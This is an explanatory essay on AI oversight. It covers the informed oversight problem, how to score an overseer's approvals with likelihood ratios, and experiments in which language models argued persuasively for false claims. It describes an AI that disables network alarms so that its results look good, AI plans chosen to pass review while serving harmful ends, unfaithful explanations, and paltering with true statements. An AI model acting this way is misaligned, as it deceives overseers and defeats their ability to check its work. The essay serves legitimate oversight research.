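# Persuasive but Wrong AI Explanations: Testing Whether an Overseer Has Understood

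## What it means to endorse an AI's proposal because its explanation makes sense

AI oversight means deciding whether to accept what an AI system proposes, such as an answer, a piece of software or a plan of action. The overseer is the person who decides, sometimes with help from other AI systems. AI systems can usually give reasons for what they propose, and overseers often give an explanation-based endorsement, which means they approve a proposal because they read the reasons and found that they made sense. Patients and clients approve the advice of doctors and engineers in much the same way. But people also accept fluent explanations of false answers, and an AI's explanation can seem reasonable while having little to do with how the AI reached its answer. How much an endorsement should count depends on what the overseer has understood and on what could be wrong with the explanation.

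In 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument the overseer can't understand. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or reject it because nobody understands the argument. Rejecting it means losing whatever benefits such designs offer, and the loss is permanent if the overseer rejects them as a policy.

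People test most things they don't understand by approving them and watching the results, and this often works. It works badly when a single failure would be very harmful or when the AI can influence what the overseer sees. Christiano illustrates the second case with an AI that guards a computer network. Its owner rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened, so the AI looks for actions that will lead the owner to conclude there was no attack. One such action is disabling the alarms, which makes the AI's results look excellent to the owner even if attacks occur.

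A middle course is for the overseer to ask the AI to explain itself, approve what the overseer understands and refuse the rest. Most explanation-based endorsement works this way. The difficulty, which Christiano also raised, is that proposals don't divide neatly into those the overseer understands and those the overseer doesn't. Any real action has many consequences the overseer understands and many the overseer doesn't, including some nobody has thought of. The rule "only approve what you understand" is usable only once someone has specified what the overseer needs to understand, and how much.

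### The informed oversight problem

To judge an action, an overseer has to know enough about it, which is hard to guarantee when the action was chosen by a capable AI whose rewards depend on the judgement. Researchers call this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it formally. An agent A produces an action y, and an overseer B gives it a score, B(y). B cares about the action's true value, U(y). If B's score is an estimate whose errors A cannot foresee, A can do no better than to pursue U, but if A can foresee an error, it gains by exploiting it.

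An overseer can have this problem even when it is smarter than the AI. In one of Christiano's early examples, someone asks an AI for original art. If the AI copies an obscure picture, it has information about the picture's origin that a far more intelligent overseer may lack. The overseer needs to know the particular facts that bear on the action it is judging.

The problem came to prominence through iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for supervising AI systems that will eventually surpass their supervisors. A human begins by training a weak AI. As the AI's abilities approach the human's, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, and together they oversee the training of a stronger version. Copies of that version become the next set of assistants. The hope is that the overseer stays smarter than the AI in training at every round. But an AI in training absorbs many regularities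 from its data, and nothing in the scheme so far ensures that the team scoring its actions has found the same ones. Christiano therefore required that the overseer know every particular thing the AI knows.

Christiano considered rewarding an AI for explaining what it knows to its overseer. As Saunders describes the idea in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, the AI chooses an action and an explanation together, and its reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders notes that this scheme is weak when a good explanation would lower the rating. The two parts of the reward then conflict, just when the overseer most needs the information. *informed oversight*, the LessWrong copy of the Arbital article, discusses a different remedy, which is to let the overseer see the AI's thought processes directly. This helps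 only if the overseer understands something of how the AI's mind is built.

Christiano had two further doubts about using explanations to aid judgement. An overseer sometimes needs help seeing why an action is *bad*, and an AI arguing for its own proposal has no reason to provide that help. Some of what an AI knows may also rest on patterns in its training data that are too complex for any hint to convey.

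In the worst case, an AI searches for a plan that serves some harmful end and also looks good to the overseer when submitted with an ordinary explanation. Asking for reasons doesn't protect the overseer, because the search has already selected for reasons the overseer will accept. Continued training might remove the harmful end by favouring AI systems that care more about looking good to the overseer and less about that end. Even without a harmful end, though, an AI that tries hard enough to look good will find the places where the overseer's judgement fails.

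Some people took the danger of persuasive text seriously enough to consider rationing it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* being a commentary on Christiano's scheme, contrasts

 two kinds of overseer. One is a person who reads whatever the task involves, for anything from fifteen minutes to a day. The worry is that some input, a misleading philosophical argument for instance, could corrupt that person's judgement, and that the corruption could then spread to the other copies working on the problem. The alternative is an overseer who only ever sees inputs from a small fixed set. Christiano guessed that a set of about 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not, which in ordinary English is the difference between roughly 10 words and 38. An overseer who reads ten words at a time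 is hard to talk into anything, but also loses the tacit knowledge that people bring to a task when they see it whole.

### Three grades of understanding

Nearly all overseers read the full explanation, but they may mean different things when they report that they understood it. They may mean only that they followed it, which is to say that they read each step, had no objection and felt that it made sense. Rederivation is more demanding, because the overseer has to reach the conclusion again without looking at the explanation. Predicting what follows is usually harder still. The overseer may predict what the AI will do on new inputs (behaviour prediction) or what a proposed strategy will bring about in the world (consequence prediction).

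Philosophers distrusted the feeling of having understood an explanation long before AI systems gave explanations. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, pointed out that a poor explanation may resolve a person's perplexity and give them a sense of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) adds the example of conspiracy theorists, who can have a very rich sense of understanding. Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

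What the real thing requires is a matter of dispute, but the philosopher Alison Hills has given a list that is concrete enough to use. It concerns "understanding why": grasping that some fact *q* is the reason why *p*. Take *p* to be that a high-energy electron accelerator needs a large ring, and *q* to be that electrons radiate energy away as they turn, and lose more of it in a tighter curve. Hills's six abilities, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets them out, then come to this:

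1. following someone else's explanation of why the ring must be large;
2. explaining it in one's own words;
3. concluding, from the fact about energy loss, that the ring must be large;
4. drawing the right conclusion from a different fact, for example that protons are much heavier and radiate far less, so that energy loss does not force a large ring on a proton machine;
5. giving energy loss as the reason when told only that the electron ring must be large;
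6. giving the right reason in the altered case.

Hills holds that understanding why *p* requires all six abilities, though she allows that each comes in degrees and that some cases may require more. An overseer who has followed an explanation has shown only the first. Rederivation draws mainly on the third. Prediction is closest to the fourth, since it applies the reason to a case that the explanation did not cover.

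Hills also separates understanding from knowledge. Testimony can justify a belief, but it is not usually a good way to gain understanding. An overseer who takes a reliable AI's word that the ring is large because of energy loss may well know this, but still be unable to say what would change if protons replaced the electrons.

Christoph Kelp challenges the view that understanding consists in abilities by imagining an omniscient being that never draws an inference or makes a prediction, yet seems to understand everything. Philosophers who favour abilities can reply that knowing every proposition is not enough for understanding, which leaves the dispute unresolved. The dispute matters little to an overseer, because abilities can indicate understanding even if they don't constitute it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) draws this distinction. On its account, a person understands a domain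 if they have a mental model, sensitive to the domain's structure, that helps them predict and compress its data. Explaining concisely, predicting, handling counterfactuals and solving hard new cases are good signs of such a model because humans, at least, find it difficult to do all of these consistently without one.

A clear explanation is evidence about whoever gives it. When a colleague explains something well, the listener reasonably infers that the colleague is competent, and this habit has served people well. It is less safe to infer from an AI's fluent explanation that the AI has a sound model of the subject. Even if it does, the explanation doesn't show that the overseer has understood.

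Research on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, has moved towards treating understanding as a set of abilities because researchers can test abilities. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, sort these abilities into six clusters. In their example of a system that ranks job applicants, *recognising* means reading the output as a ranking, *assessing* means telling when a ranking is inadequate, and *predicting* means saying in advance how the system will rank a given applicant. The next levels are *intervening*, which means changing the inputs or the system to get a chosen result, and *explaining* how the result arises. The highest is *designing* such a system.

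Which ability matters depends on the job. A rejected applicant who suspects unfair treatment needs to assess one decision. An auditor has to assess the system's overall behaviour and predict whether it will stay fair. Approving a single answer likewise requires less of an overseer than approving an AI to give answers unattended.

Speith and colleagues draw their clusters as a pyramid but warn that a person can have a higher ability without a lower one. For example, someone may be able to explain how a system produced an output but not know the subject well enough to say whether the output was any good. Reaching one of the three grades therefore doesn't guarantee the ones below it.

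*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants predicted an AI's decisions well but could not name its rule. Participants saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. The explanation was a heatmap over each curve, highlighting the stretch that mattered. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could name the AI's rule afterwards; nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of them may have understood the rule but lacked the words for it, since a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to describe. Even so, accurate prediction was poor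 evidence that a participant could state the rule. Naming the rule was better evidence that a participant could predict accurately, since 12 of the 14 people who named it also predicted well.

### Two ways for an explanation to be wrong

An overseer may fail to understand an explanation, but the explanation itself can also be at fault, in two ways that people often confuse. An *unsound* explanation does not support its conclusion, because a premise is false, a step fails or decisive evidence is missing. An *unfaithful* explanation misreports what led the AI to its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

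The two faults are independent, and a small example is enough to show it. Someone asks an AI whether 91 is a prime number, one that only 1 and itself divide. The AI answers that it is not, which is correct. Here are four ways it might have got there and accounted for itself:

| What led the AI to its answer | The explanation it gives | Sound? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It found that 7 × 13 = 91 | 7 × 13 = 91 | Yes | Yes |
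| It copied the answer from a note left in the question | 7 × 13 = 91 | Yes | No |
| It added the digits, got 10, and reasoned that 91 is not prime because 10 is not | The digits add up to 10, which is not prime | No | Yes |
| It copied the answer from the note | The digits add up to 10, which is not prime | No | No |

The answer is correct in every case, so a correct answer doesn't show that an explanation has either property. The digit rule is worthless, because the digits of 19 also add up to 10 and 19 is prime. Still, the AI that used the rule and reported it was accurately describing its own reasoning. The AI that copied the answer and then offered the multiplication gave a valid proof but misstated where its answer came from.

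An overseer can check by hand whether the multiplication is sound. To check whether it is faithful, the overseer needs evidence about the AI, such as what it answers when someone removes or changes the note, because an AI that did the multiplication and an AI that copied the note produce exactly the same words.

How much each fault matters depends on what the overseer is approving. If the overseer only needs to know whether 91 is prime, the multiplication is enough, and the AI's cheating doesn't matter. If the overseer is deciding whether to let the AI test numbers unsupervised, the cheating is the most important fact about it, since its next note may be wrong. The AI that openly admits to adding digits is also unfit for the job, but a person who has read its explanation can predict that it will call 19 composite.

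Baer and colleagues tested how well people predict an AI's decisions when its explanations become less faithful. For some participants, they shifted the heatmap so that only 70% of the highlighted area covered the stretch that determined the AI's decision. Average accuracy in predicting the AI fell from 69% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their simulated AI was always right, so an explanation that was faithful to the AI was also correct about the task. They point out that this isn't guaranteed in real systems. A model can learn a spurious pattern, and an explanation that accurately describes that pattern will be faithful to the model but wrong about the task.

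Unsoundness is likely to be harder to spot in a case like the accelerator than in a sum about digits. Every sentence of the AI's argument might be true and every step valid, yet the argument might omit a test in which the magnets overheated. An overseer who follows the argument will find nothing to object to, and rederiving the conclusion from the same premises will not reveal the omission. The explanation may also be faithful to the AI's reasoning, because the AI may never have considered the test. The fault would be exposed by checking a forecast of the magnets' behavior against a trial, or by someone with a reason to bring up the missing test.

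## How to score an approval given on an explanation

When an overseer approves an explanation, the explanation may be sound or the overseer may have missed a fault, and a single approval is not enough to tell which. But if someone else already knows which of the AI's answers were right, a series of approvals can be used to measure how reliable that overseer's approval is for that kind of question.

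### The likelihood ratio

The tester has the AI answer questions whose correct answers are known and explain each of its answers. The tester then picks a set with many right and many wrong answers. The overseer reads each answer and its explanation, without seeing the answer key, and accepts or rejects the answer. The tester calculates the share of right answers the overseer accepted and the share of wrong answers the overseer accepted, then divides the first by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

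Suppose an overseer accepts 80 of 100 right answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones. The ratio is 2, so this overseer is twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. An overseer who accepts 80 of each has a ratio of 1. One who accepts everything also has a ratio of 1, as does one who tosses a coin, on average. At a ratio of 1, an approval gives no information about whether the answer is right, however carefully the overseer read.

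The ratio also fixes how far an approval should move someone's confidence. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an accepted answer is right:

P(right | accepted) = P(accepted | right) × P(right) ÷ P(accepted)

The probability that an accepted answer is wrong has the same form, with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing one equation by the other gets rid of P(accepted), which appears in both:

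P(right | accepted) ÷ P(wrong | accepted) = [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [P(accepted | right) ÷ P(accepted | wrong)]

The posterior odds, on the left, are the odds that the answer is right once the overseer has approved it. They equal the prior odds (first bracket), which are the odds before the approval, times the likelihood ratio (second bracket).

An AI's record often matters more than an overseer's approval. If an AI is right on 90% of a certain kind of question, the prior odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1. Approval by an overseer who is twice as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one raises those odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If the AI is right only half the time, the same approval raises the probability from 50% to about 67%.

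Rejections have a ratio as well. The overseer in the example rejected 20 of the 100 right answers and 60 of the 100 wrong ones, a ratio of one third. For the more reliable AI, a rejection lowers the odds that an answer is right from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1, so the answer is still 75% likely to be right.

A tester can inflate the ratio by planting obvious mistakes. Mistakes the AI really made are better, because those are the kind the overseer will face later. The tester should also report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers along with the ratio. An overseer who accepts 2% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones has a ratio of 2 but rejects 98% of the right answers. A ratio measured on one kind of reader, question and AI may also not carry over to another. For example, a physicist who judges accelerator designs well could easily be misled about contract law.

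### Why agreement, accuracy and satisfaction are poor substitutes

Counting how often an overseer agrees with the AI is easier because it doesn't require an answer key. But agreement rises whether the overseer accepts more right answers or more wrong ones, and an overseer who accepts everything scores 100%.

Overall accuracy, which has to be scored against the correct answers, can mislead because it depends on the mix of right and wrong AI answers. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also read an explanation written by a large language model. Compared with the same people's unaided judgements, accuracy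 rose by 7.7 percentage points with the explanation and by 4.8 without it.

On those figures the explanation was the better aid, but the overall gain depended on the AI giving five right answers for every wrong one. When the AI was right, the explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 points and the bare answer raised it by 8.6. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy by 21.1 points and the bare answer lowered it by 14.6. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the explanation would lower their accuracy by about 4 points and the bare answer by 3. The explanation would be the better aid only if the AI were right in more than about 58% of cases.

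Trust ratings have a different weakness because they concern the AI as a whole. Someone may have good reason to trust an AI that is right 90% of the time and still be unable to identify the 10% of answers that are wrong.

Satisfaction is no better a measure. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases each. Some of the radiologists had help from GPT-4. One group read a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis. Another read a list of five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a short justification for each. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists with the step-by-step explanation followed it about 30% of the time. Those with the list followed a wrong top diagnosis 63% of the time if its justification was accurate, and 80% if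 the justification was wrong too. Yet the groups rated the AI's advice about equally helpful.

People may also value an explanation that has no visible effect on their decisions. The participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations of an AI's advice on shift plans, but they did not accept more of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan, which suggests that they read the explanation instead of checking the plan. A satisfaction survey would not have revealed this.

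### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment that fits this procedure closely. They wanted readers who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem, so they recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The AI, DeepSeek R1, had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

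There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw its reasoning trace (or chain of thought), which is the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. A third saw a summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show. A fourth read a justification written after the answer was fixed (a post-hoc explanation), which argued only for the answer. The last group read arguments both for and against the answer.

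| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | A 50% prior becomes | A 90% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 53% | 91% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 58% | 93% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 56% | 92% |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 56% | 92% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 59% | 93% |

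Learning that a reader of the reasoning trace accepted an answer should raise a person's confidence in it only slightly. Someone who was undecided should move from 50% to 58%. If the AI was already right 90% of the time, the approval adds less than three percentage points.

Multiplying the ratios from several weak approvals is valid only if the overseers make their mistakes independently. Even then, at 1.39 each, it would take 14 approvals to get from 50% to 99%. People who read the same explanation are likely to be misled by the same step, and if they all are, the later approvals add almost nothing to the first.

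The samples are also small, at about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones in each group. Treating those judgements as independent gives a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.7 with the reasoning trace and 0.9 to 1.4 with the answer alone. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone. To have a good chance of distinguishing a ratio of 1.39 from one of 1.11, a tester would need more than 400 judgements of each kind in each group.

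Palod and colleagues describe their results more strongly than their tables justify. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and they write that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among the people who saw only the answer, compared with 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the one-sided explanation. They acknowledge the high figure in a footnote and attribute it to the readers' limited knowledge of the subjects.

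They also single out the two-sided format, which gives arguments for and against, as the only one that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the trace were just as accurate, at 60.4%, with the same 21-point gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Only the one-sided explanation raised both. These results suggest that explanations probably helped these readers a little, but that their approval was still weak evidence.

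The helpfulness ratings are more troubling. After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Their verdicts on the answer were correct 55.8% of the time when they rated a trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they rated it unhelpful.

The published percentages are enough to recover the counts behind this. People rated 113 of the 200 traces helpful, 62 with right answers and 51 with wrong ones. They accepted most of both, 55 of the right answers and 43 of the wrong ones, so the acceptance rate for right answers was only 1.05 times the rate for wrong ones. Of the 87 traces they found unhelpful, 38 had right answers and 49 had wrong ones. They accepted 20 of the right answers and 11 of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.3, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when they found the trace unhelpful.

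Readers gave an explanation-based endorsement, meaning they found the explanation helpful and accepted the answer, for 55 of the 100 right answers and 43 of the 100 wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.28, so an endorsement raises a 50% prior that the answer is right to 56%. That is slightly worse than the ratio of 1.39 for all approvals of answers shown with a trace, but with counts this small the difference could easily be chance.

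In 83% of cases, people rated the one-sided post-hoc explanation helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer. This was the highest rate of any explanation, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those explanations after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they were not a record of how R1 reached its answer.

### Explanations that add agreement without adding accuracy

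Much of what overseers approve has no answer key, unlike exam problems. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied people doing a real screening job, deciding which of 48 entries to a global health competition should go forward. The 228 evaluators included 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

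Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The rationales made screeners rely more on the AI, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues found that people went along with a rationale more when it was persuasive and when it was consistent across the judging criteria, but a rationale for a bad recommendation can be both.

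Accounts of the study differ on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions. In the 2025 conference paper, both groups with AI help did better than the people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In that version, the rationales also led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's verdict had to serve as the right answer, and a panel can be wrong about which early-stage ideas deserve a chance.

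A tester would need separate likelihood ratios for recommendations to pass and recommendations to fail. Pooling them could hide the problem that Lane and colleagues worry about. Leaving that problem hidden would be unusually harmful, because an organisation sees how the entries it advances turn out but rarely learns what became of the ones it rejected.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) could score judgements against firmer answers in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants saw GPT-4o's prediction and judged either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. One group saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each judgement, everyone learned whether it was correct.

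Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect with the persuasive style. The effect tapered off with the extreme style, perhaps because the writing was too overdone to believe.

Greater reliance on an AI that was right about 70% of the time did not raise accuracy, apparently because much of the extra reliance went to wrong predictions. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following 3 more of every 100 right predictions and 7 more of every 100 wrong ones leaves accuracy unchanged. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. Either pattern moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. For example, if acceptance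 rises from 80% to 90% for right answers and from 60% to 70% for wrong ones, the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.29.

### Where explanations helped

Explanations sometimes improve judgement by a wide margin. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave university students ten hard questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Students who read the model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, while the comparison group, which had no explanations, got 48.5% right.

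Students given the explanations accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers. For wrong answers, Cohen and colleagues report a "recovery" rate of 47.5%, which counts only cases where a student rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one. Each question had four options, so some students may have rejected the AI's wrong answer and chosen another wrong one. Students therefore accepted at most 52.5% of the AI's wrong answers, and the likelihood ratio was at least 89.2 ÷ 52.5, or about 1.7. That raises a 50% prior to at least 63% and a 90% prior to at least 94%, which is better than any result in the exam experiment.

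The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern. In one study, students saw the AI's answer first and then its explanation. When the AI was wrong, they got about 34% of the puzzles right both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. The study had only 27 students, so it could have missed a modest effect.

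An LSAT explanation is easier to check than an explanation of a visual puzzle, because the explanation and everything needed to assess the argument are in words on the page. A student who reads that option B "assumes what it sets out to prove" can reread option B to see whether it does. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a reader has to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle into shapes before checking it. The readers in the exam experiment were even worse off, because Palod and colleagues had chosen problems those readers could not check.

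The LSAT explanations were also unusual because the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options, so students could compare what it wrote about its own choice with what it wrote about the others. This format can't fully explain the students' results, because explanations written by human experts also covered every option at similar length, and students did worse with them. In the radiology experiment, listing five diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow a wrong one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named possibilities looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others, but on a multiple-choice test the list really is complete.

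Expertise matters too, though its effect is easy to overstate. In the dermatology study, Xu and colleagues set a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph, and found that medical students relied on the AI more than primary care physicians did. Wrong AI answers barely changed the accuracy of the 153 physicians, but this is weak evidence that they resisted the AI. Without it, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose, and a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change.

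The radiologists' results show more clearly what experts can do. Radiologists who got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed the AI in 81% to 90% of cases when it was right and 25% to 31% when it was wrong, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. With the step-by-step explanation, the figures were 91% to 94% and 30%. Either way, they were about 3 times as likely to follow the AI when it was right as when it was wrong, so the step-by-step explanation seems to have added little to their ability to tell good advice from bad. A ratio of 3 raises a 50% prior that the AI is right to 75%. Some of that increase must come from the radiologists' own knowledge, since a doctor who would have reached the AI's diagnosis unaided also counts as following it.

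The group with step-by-step explanations made more correct diagnoses than the group with the bare diagnosis, by 7.2 points. But the AI was also right more often when prompted to explain its steps, in 80% of cases against 75%. The group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI's output was correct. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, though that comparison leaves out many of the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

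How much an explanation can add depends on what the reader could already judge without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues this by reanalysing two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, which they did poorly on their own, and all three kinds of explanation helped them. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they were missing. The exam experiment hints at the same pattern. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace, though few judgements fell into that group.

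An explanation makes an overseer's approval better evidence only if it contains something that differs between right and wrong answers and that the overseer can notice, such as a contradiction with the question or a step the overseer can recompute. If explanations of wrong answers look just like explanations of right ones to the overseer, reading them can make the overseer more willing to approve but can't help the overseer tell right answers from wrong ones. A tester can find out which is happening by comparing the approval rate for right answers with the rate for wrong ones, as a ratio, first when the overseer sees only the answer and then when the overseer also sees the explanation. A good result holds only for the kind of explanation tested, and it could disappear if the AI began to argue deliberately for false answers.

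## Arguments for false claims, and why a careful reader misses the fault

In most of the experiments so far, the AI was explaining its own best attempt at an answer. An AI that sets out to defend a false claim can pick facts and wording to suit that claim. When researchers told AI systems to argue for false claims, people on average found the false case about as persuasive as the true one.

### An AI told to argue for the false side

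*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory by text with a chatbot, which the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-checker judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

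The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by further training. The 1,092 participants started with an average belief in the theory of 55. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two changes could be due to chance.

Participants also rated the false case as better argued, giving its arguments 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84 for the other side, and said it contained more that was new to them. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among the people the chatbot had misled. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued for the theory was partly agreeing with them, which may explain some of its higher ratings. But an overseer is in the same position whenever an AI proposes something the overseer already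 half believes.

The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, and the results were much the same. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the chatbot supplied made-up evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the chatbot rebutted the false claims.

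Arguing for the true side had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with only 7% of those who heard the case for it. A very large change in belief was thus some evidence that the chatbot had argued for the true side. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a person who starts at 55 can fall 55 points but rise only 45.

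When the chatbot told misled participants what had been false, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately and said outright that the AI had misled them. An overseer who has approved a false answer is usually not told.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the effect in the first experiment, while arguing against it stayed about as effective as before. Some of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the chatbot didn't really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of the ordinary GPT-4o's in the second experiment.

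The chatbot could persuade people of a false theory without making many false claims. Even in the first experiment, the fact-checker rated only 26.5% of its checkable claims for the theories as false, and under the truthfulness instruction the share was 5.9%. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the quarter of pro-theory conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. An overseer who checks every claim against a reliable source could find nearly all of them true and still end up believing something false.

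The fourth experiment compared four of the strongest models at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued for it in only 21%, argued against it in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. Training can evidently produce a model that won't readily argue for a falsehood, but a reader can't tell from a good argument whether such a model wrote it.

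Among the three models that complied, the most persuasive one made the smallest share of false claims. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims were false, compared with 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. The case against a theory cut the share of participants willing to post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points, while the case for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points with any model. An overseer who has to sign an approval might be more careful than one who only reports being convinced, but the experiment didn't test that.

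### Explanations of wrong verdicts

An AI can mislead someone in a sentence or two, without a long conversation in which to adapt to them. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3, an early language model, write one honest explanation of why each news headline was true or false, and another arguing for the wrong verdict. The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half also saw an explanation.

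A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 of a point and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Participants also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, but that comparison is weaker evidence because someone who already leans towards the truth has little to revise when the AI agrees.

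Danry and colleagues broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion and judged whether the premises, if true, would support the verdict. Where they would not, participants found the explanation less credible and were misled less. So people notice some bad reasoning, but this doesn't protect them from an explanation whose logic is good but whose premise is false. Participants' scores on a test of whether people stop to question a tempting first answer made no significant difference to how far the wrong verdicts moved them, with or without an explanation.

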